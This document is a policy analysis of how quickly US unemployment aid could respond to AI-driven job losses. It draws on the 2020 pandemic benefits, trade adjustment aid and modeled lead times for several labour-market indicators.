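Congress acted fast in the spring of 2020. Weekly claims for unemployment benefits jumped from 211,000 to 6.6 million, according to *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (Evermore, 2026), a policy brief from the workers' advocacy group NELP. On March 27 Congress passed the CARES Act, which created three programmes: a $600 weekly top-up, benefits for self-employed people and others who didn't normally qualify, and up to 13 more weeks for people whose benefits had run out.

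Nearly all the states signed up within two days, but their claimants waited much longer. The table combines audit figures from the Labor Department Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2021) with the history of American trade aid in Leibenluft's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026).

| Help | Year of the law | Time from the law to the first help |
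|---|---|---|
| $600 weekly top-up | 2020 | 25 days on average |
| Benefits for the self-employed and others | 2020 | 38 days on average |
| Extra weeks of benefit | 2020 | 50 days on average |
| Aid for workers displaced by trade | 1962 | About 7 years |
| Fund for communities that lost jobs to the North American trade agreement | 1993 | More than 3 years |

The averages for 2020 cover a wide range, from 3 days to 111. The auditors blamed old computer systems, too few staff and late guidance from Washington. States with modern systems set up the programmes "significantly faster", according to Route Fifty's *Labor Department IG* (2021). A state's first payment also didn't mean that all its claimants had been paid. The auditors looked closely at 12 states and found none that could show it had paid 87% of the newly eligible claimants within 21 days, the usual standard for ordinary benefits.

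Extending the aid proved harder than starting it. The $600 top-up expired at the end of July 2020. On August 8 President Trump ordered a smaller replacement, but its money ran out on September 5, before half the states had set it up. Congress and the president didn't agree on a new top-up of $300 until December 27, five months after the first one lapsed. States then paused payments while they reprogrammed their computers. Evermore writes that officials had to do "something entirely new on a grand scale with no lead time".

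Trade aid took longer because workers at first had to prove that imports resulting from trade agreements were the major cause of their layoffs. The president of the steelworkers' union proposed the aid in 1954, and Congress passed it in 1962 as Trade Adjustment Assistance. For more than six years, officials approved none of the 26 applications they received. Congress loosened the test in 1974, and officials approved 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981.

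The programme still reached few of the people hurt by Chinese imports. Leibenluft cites an estimate by Autor, Dorn and Hanson that the imports eliminated as many as 2 million jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006 the programme covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 entered training annually. Even in its later years a petition took 61 days to process on average, according to 2021 congressional testimony quoted by the Progressive Policy Institute. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022. The fact sheet *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2024) reports that by December 2024, 995 petitions covering 150,058 workers were waiting for investigations that officials could no longer carry out.

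A worker would find it harder to prove that she lost her job to AI than to imports. Imports appear in customs records, but nobody records how much software influenced a hiring decision. An aid programme that required this proof would probably repeat the delays of the 1960s.

### Three invented shocks

The lead time can still be worked out for imaginary shocks. Suppose that employers eliminate 4 million of the roughly 40 million jobs in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, at a steady pace, over 20 years, over three years or within a year. Count the harm as having arrived when the first million jobs have gone, which takes 60, 9 and 3 months. Then

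net lead time = *H* + *T* − *D* − *P* − *A*

where *H* is how long before the first job losses an indicator starts to move, *T* is the time from the first job loss to the millionth, *D* is the time to detect the move, *P* is the publication delay and *A* is the time to act. Set *P* at one month throughout. Set *A* at three months, one for Congress to pass a law and two for states to start paying. That is the speed of 2020, when nobody doubted the emergency, so it is optimistic for a shock whose cause economists would dispute.

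The months to detect each shock rest on these assumptions:

- Usage logs. AI use surges a year before the job losses, and two quarterly releases are enough to confirm it.
- Firms' plans. Managers decide on cuts six months ahead. The finance chiefs' forecast for 2026 had a margin of error of about 420,000 jobs, so a loss of 200,000 a year (the 20-year case) would not stand out, but a loss of 1.3 million a year would show in the next quarterly round.
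- Job postings. About 2% of exposed workers, or 800,000 people, leave their jobs each month. If firms shrink only by not replacing them, hiring falls by 2% in the 20-year case, 14% in the three-year case and 42% in the one-year case. A gap of 5% from other occupations is large enough to see. In the 20-year case the gap starts at 2% and grows by half a point a year, so it takes six years to get there.
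- Entry-level employment. Firms cut hiring equally at all ages, half of the young group leaves each year, and the payroll data can detect a gap of about 7 points.
- Claims. Employers make a third of the cuts through layoffs, and 58% of the people laid off file. If California has a ninth of the losses, its high-exposure claims rise by less than 1%, by 5% or by 14%. Ordinary monthly changes can reach 4%.
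- Jobless rate. People who miss out on a job take six months to find another, and a few months of survey data can detect a gap of 1.5 points, or 600,000 more unemployed people. In the 20-year case there are never more than about 100,000.

In the one-year case the head starts are half as long, because firms have less time between trying a tool and cutting jobs. All figures in the table are estimates in months, and a negative value means help would arrive after the first million jobs had been lost.

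| Indicator | Head start (20 years / 3 years / 1 year) | Time to detect (20 years / 3 years / 1 year) | Net lead time, 20 years | Net lead time, 3 years | Net lead time, 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure scores | Unknown | Weeks | No date | No date | No date |
| Usage logs | 12 / 12 / 6 | 6 / 6 / 6 | +62 | +11 | −1 |
| Firms' plans | 6 / 6 / 3 | Never / 3 / 3 | No signal | +8 | −1 |
| Job postings | 2 / 2 / 1 | 72 / 3 / 1 | −14 | +4 | −1 |
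| Entry-level employment | 0 | 120 / 12 / 3 | −64 | −7 | −4 |
| Claims by exposure | 0 | Never / 6 / 3 | No signal | −1 | −4 |
| Jobless rate of exposed workers | 0 | Never / 6 / 2 | No signal | −1 | −3 |

For job postings in the three-year case, for example, the sum is 2 + 9 − 3 − 1 − 3 = 4 months.

If the shock takes a year, help comes too late whichever indicator a government watches. This result depends on counting the harm from the first million jobs lost. Counting from the second million adds three months, which raises the values for usage logs, firms' plans and postings to +2 months. A government would then have some notice for most of the people affected, though none for the first.

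In the three-year case, only the three indicators at the start of the chain give policymakers any lead time, and they are the least reliable. New York firms expected far more AI layoffs than they later reported, and nobody knows what level of AI use puts jobs at risk. Job postings are more reliable, but officials could quickly use up the four months of lead time if they first want to rule out high interest rates as the cause. Payroll data would give more lead time if firms cut beginners' jobs first, as they seem to have done since 2022, because the gap among young workers would then open long before other workers lost jobs.

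In the 20-year case, labour-market data are nearly useless as an early warning, but a late warning matters least here. When payroll records finally showed the gap, half of the 4 million jobs would still exist, and policymakers would have ten years left to help the people in them. Most workers in such a slow decline can retire or move to other work, as Swedish workers did when their occupations shrank over three decades.

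Policymakers would have less time if they had to set up a new programme. If that took three years, as it did for the trade fund of 1993, each value would fall by another 33 months. Only the usage logs in the 20-year case would still give enough warning, with 29 months to spare.

Economists' forecasts don't fit neatly into one of these cases. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, long a sceptic about AI's effect on productivity, thinks AI will likely displace 10% of jobs within a decade, according to Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*. With more than 150 million jobs in total, that would mean losing an average of at least 125,000 a month, slightly more than in the three-year case. But if those losses were spread over the whole workforce, each occupation would shrink more slowly and the signal would be harder to see.

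### Faster data and the Labor Department's hub

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the Department of Labor to create an AI Workforce Research Hub to study AI's effect on jobs. In April 2026 the department's chief innovation officer said the hub would open in "the coming months" but couldn't give a date, according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* (2026). In July 2026 the department's *AI Workforce Hub* page listed 41 founding partners but still described the hub in the future tense.

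In August, acting Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling said the department had signed data-sharing agreements with companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon (Axios, *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data*, 2026). He promised to publish the findings and conceded that "the government does not have the data".

GovAI's researchers made four proposals for the hub in *Understanding AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, published in December 2025:

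1. AI developers share anonymised usage statistics in a form that researchers can link to employment, pay and hiring by occupation.
2. Payroll and hiring companies share their records in the same way.
3. The government adds questions on AI use to the household survey and on AI spending to a yearly survey of businesses, and keeps the AI supplement to the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey.
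4. A voluntary committee of economists analyses the combined data and publishes regular forecasts.

The first proposal could add the most lead time. If AI companies published usage data monthly instead of quarterly, two releases would take two months instead of six, raising the net lead time of usage logs in the one-year case from −1 month to +3 months. Linked records would also let researchers find out what level of use precedes job losses. The fourth proposal addresses the delay that did the most damage in the present episode, when the records existed but nobody had analysed them.

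Anthropic, xAI, ADP and the workforce-data firm Revelio Labs, four of the companies GovAI's researchers had suggested, are not on the hub's list of partners. The list does include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Indeed, Lightcast and LinkedIn.

A bill Senator Jim Banks introduced in December 2025 would require the department to set up the hub and track how workers move between jobs that AI affects. It would also make employers disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). At a Senate hearing in July 2026, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center asked for employers' wage records to include each worker's occupation. If states collected this, researchers could follow clerks in nearly every hospital instead of only in hospitals that use one payroll company.

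Requiring companies to give longer notice would help less. New Jersey legislators have proposed 90 days' notice, instead of the federal 60, when an employer lays off more than 25 people because of AI, according to MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks* (2026). That would add a month, but only for layoffs the employer admits were due to AI.

### Aid that starts by itself

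A government can also act faster by writing its response into law beforehand. The United States already extends unemployment benefits automatically in states where unemployment is high, but the existing triggers can activate late, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. A Senate bill would replace those triggers. According to a summary from Senator Bennet's office (2025), the bill would provide 13 extra weeks of benefits when the three-month average unemployment rate reached 5.5%, in a state or nationally, or when the national average rose at least half a percentage point above its low of the past year.

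It is possible to check when the half-point rule would fire in the three cases. Half a point is about 800,000 unemployed people.

- Within a year: unemployment passes that level in the third month. Because the rule uses a three-month average, it fires on the fourth month's data, published in the fifth, two months after the first million jobs have gone.
- Over three years: if people find work within six months, no more than about 670,000 are unemployed at once, and the rule never fires. If they take a year, it fires on the ninth month's data, about a month after the first million.
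- Over 20 years: it never fires.

Compared with the fastest new law, the rule would therefore save time only by removing the month or more Congress needs to pass a bill and by letting states program their computers in advance. One clear advantage is that nobody has to prove that AI caused the rise.

Triggers based on unemployment benefit claims may also respond late. In 2026 claims have not been rising along with unemployment, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*. If a smaller share of jobless people claim benefits, claims take longer to reach the threshold.

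Anthropic (2026) proposed a broader scheme in June, with three levels of response tied mainly to the jobless rate. At around 5%, the government would prepare and expand measures such as wage insurance, which tops up the pay of displaced workers who take worse-paid jobs. At around 10%, it would extend benefits and retraining, and might regulate how fast firms replace people. If the rate rose above past peaks, it would look for new ways to share income. The first level is cautious, but the second comes very late. Unemployment was 4% in November 2026, so about 9.6 million more people would have to be out of work for it to reach 10%. That is more than twice the number of jobs lost in any of the three cases.

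A trigger could instead use an earlier indicator, such as a fall in job postings for exposed occupations. If that cut the time needed to act from three months to one, the net lead time of postings in the one-year case would rise from −1 month to +1 month. But the trigger would then start payments in every slump that hit office work, and it would depend on exposure scores, which vary by rater. SCSP's task force also recommends setting thresholds in advance and increasing support in line with need, which limits the cost of a mistake.

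### Acting before the evidence is clear

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). They warned that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy faster than the Industrial Revolution did and displace many workers. They said economists, governments and companies must start building institutions to steer the change. Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, argued that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late".

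The one-year case supports him, since no indicator in that case gives enough notice to design anything. The list of signatories also carries some weight because it includes people who disagree about AI, such as Acemoglu and Stanford's Erik Brynjolfsson. However, some signatories work for companies whose products would cause the disruption, including the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic, and Korinek, who is on leave at Anthropic. *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that the statement is not a policy platform, so a legislator who agreed with all of it would still have to decide what to do.

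Critics think it is too early for that decision. Larry Dignan of Constellation Research objected that the signatories rely on words like "could" and "may" and that some layoffs blamed on AI look like corrections for over-hiring. He argued against building guardrails around an unproven transformation. Palagashvili told senators that part of the slowdown in hiring young people may have begun before the major generative models came out. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of exposure and found that they disagree most about the jobs people most want to flag, such as telemarketers and tax preparers. A government that acted early on one of these measures might help the wrong workers.

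The cost of a false alarm depends on the remedy. If acting costs *C*, saves *B* in a real shock and saves nothing otherwise, then acting pays when

*p* × *B* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the alarm is real. If only 31% of alarms are real, as in the earlier invented example, the saving has to be more than 3.2 times the cost.

Retraining could easily fail this test. The best-known evaluation of trade aid, which Mathematica published in 2012, put the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant after four years. A later study by Benjamin Hyman followed workers for longer and compared applicants whose cases went to strict officials with those whose cases went to lenient ones. Hyman found that those who retrained earned about $50,000 more over ten years, after giving up about $10,000 while they studied. His method compares more similar workers, so retraining probably does help people who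 have lost their jobs. But a bookkeeper who gives up $10,000 of income to retrain when their job was never in danger may gain nothing.

Generous early aid for displaced workers could also give politicians an excuse to avoid decisions about how firms use AI. Leibenluft argues that politicians used trade aid this way, to avoid trade policies that might have prevented job losses.

Repairs to unemployment insurance are a safer choice because they help in any recession. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* favours them over a special programme for displaced coders. Bipartisan commissions recommended such repairs in 1980 and 1996, but Congress has still not passed most of them. In 2021 Congress gave the Labor Department $2 billion to fight fraud and pay people faster, then halved funding for that work in 2023. Evermore reports that the Trump administration also took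 back money that states had already received.

The inspector general estimated that at least $39.2 billion of the pandemic payments made by January 2, 2021, were improper. Suppose spending $2 billion on better systems could have prevented a quarter of that, or $9.8 billion. The spending would pay for itself if the chance of another surge in claims during the life of those systems was above about 20%, whether from AI, a financial crisis or another pandemic.
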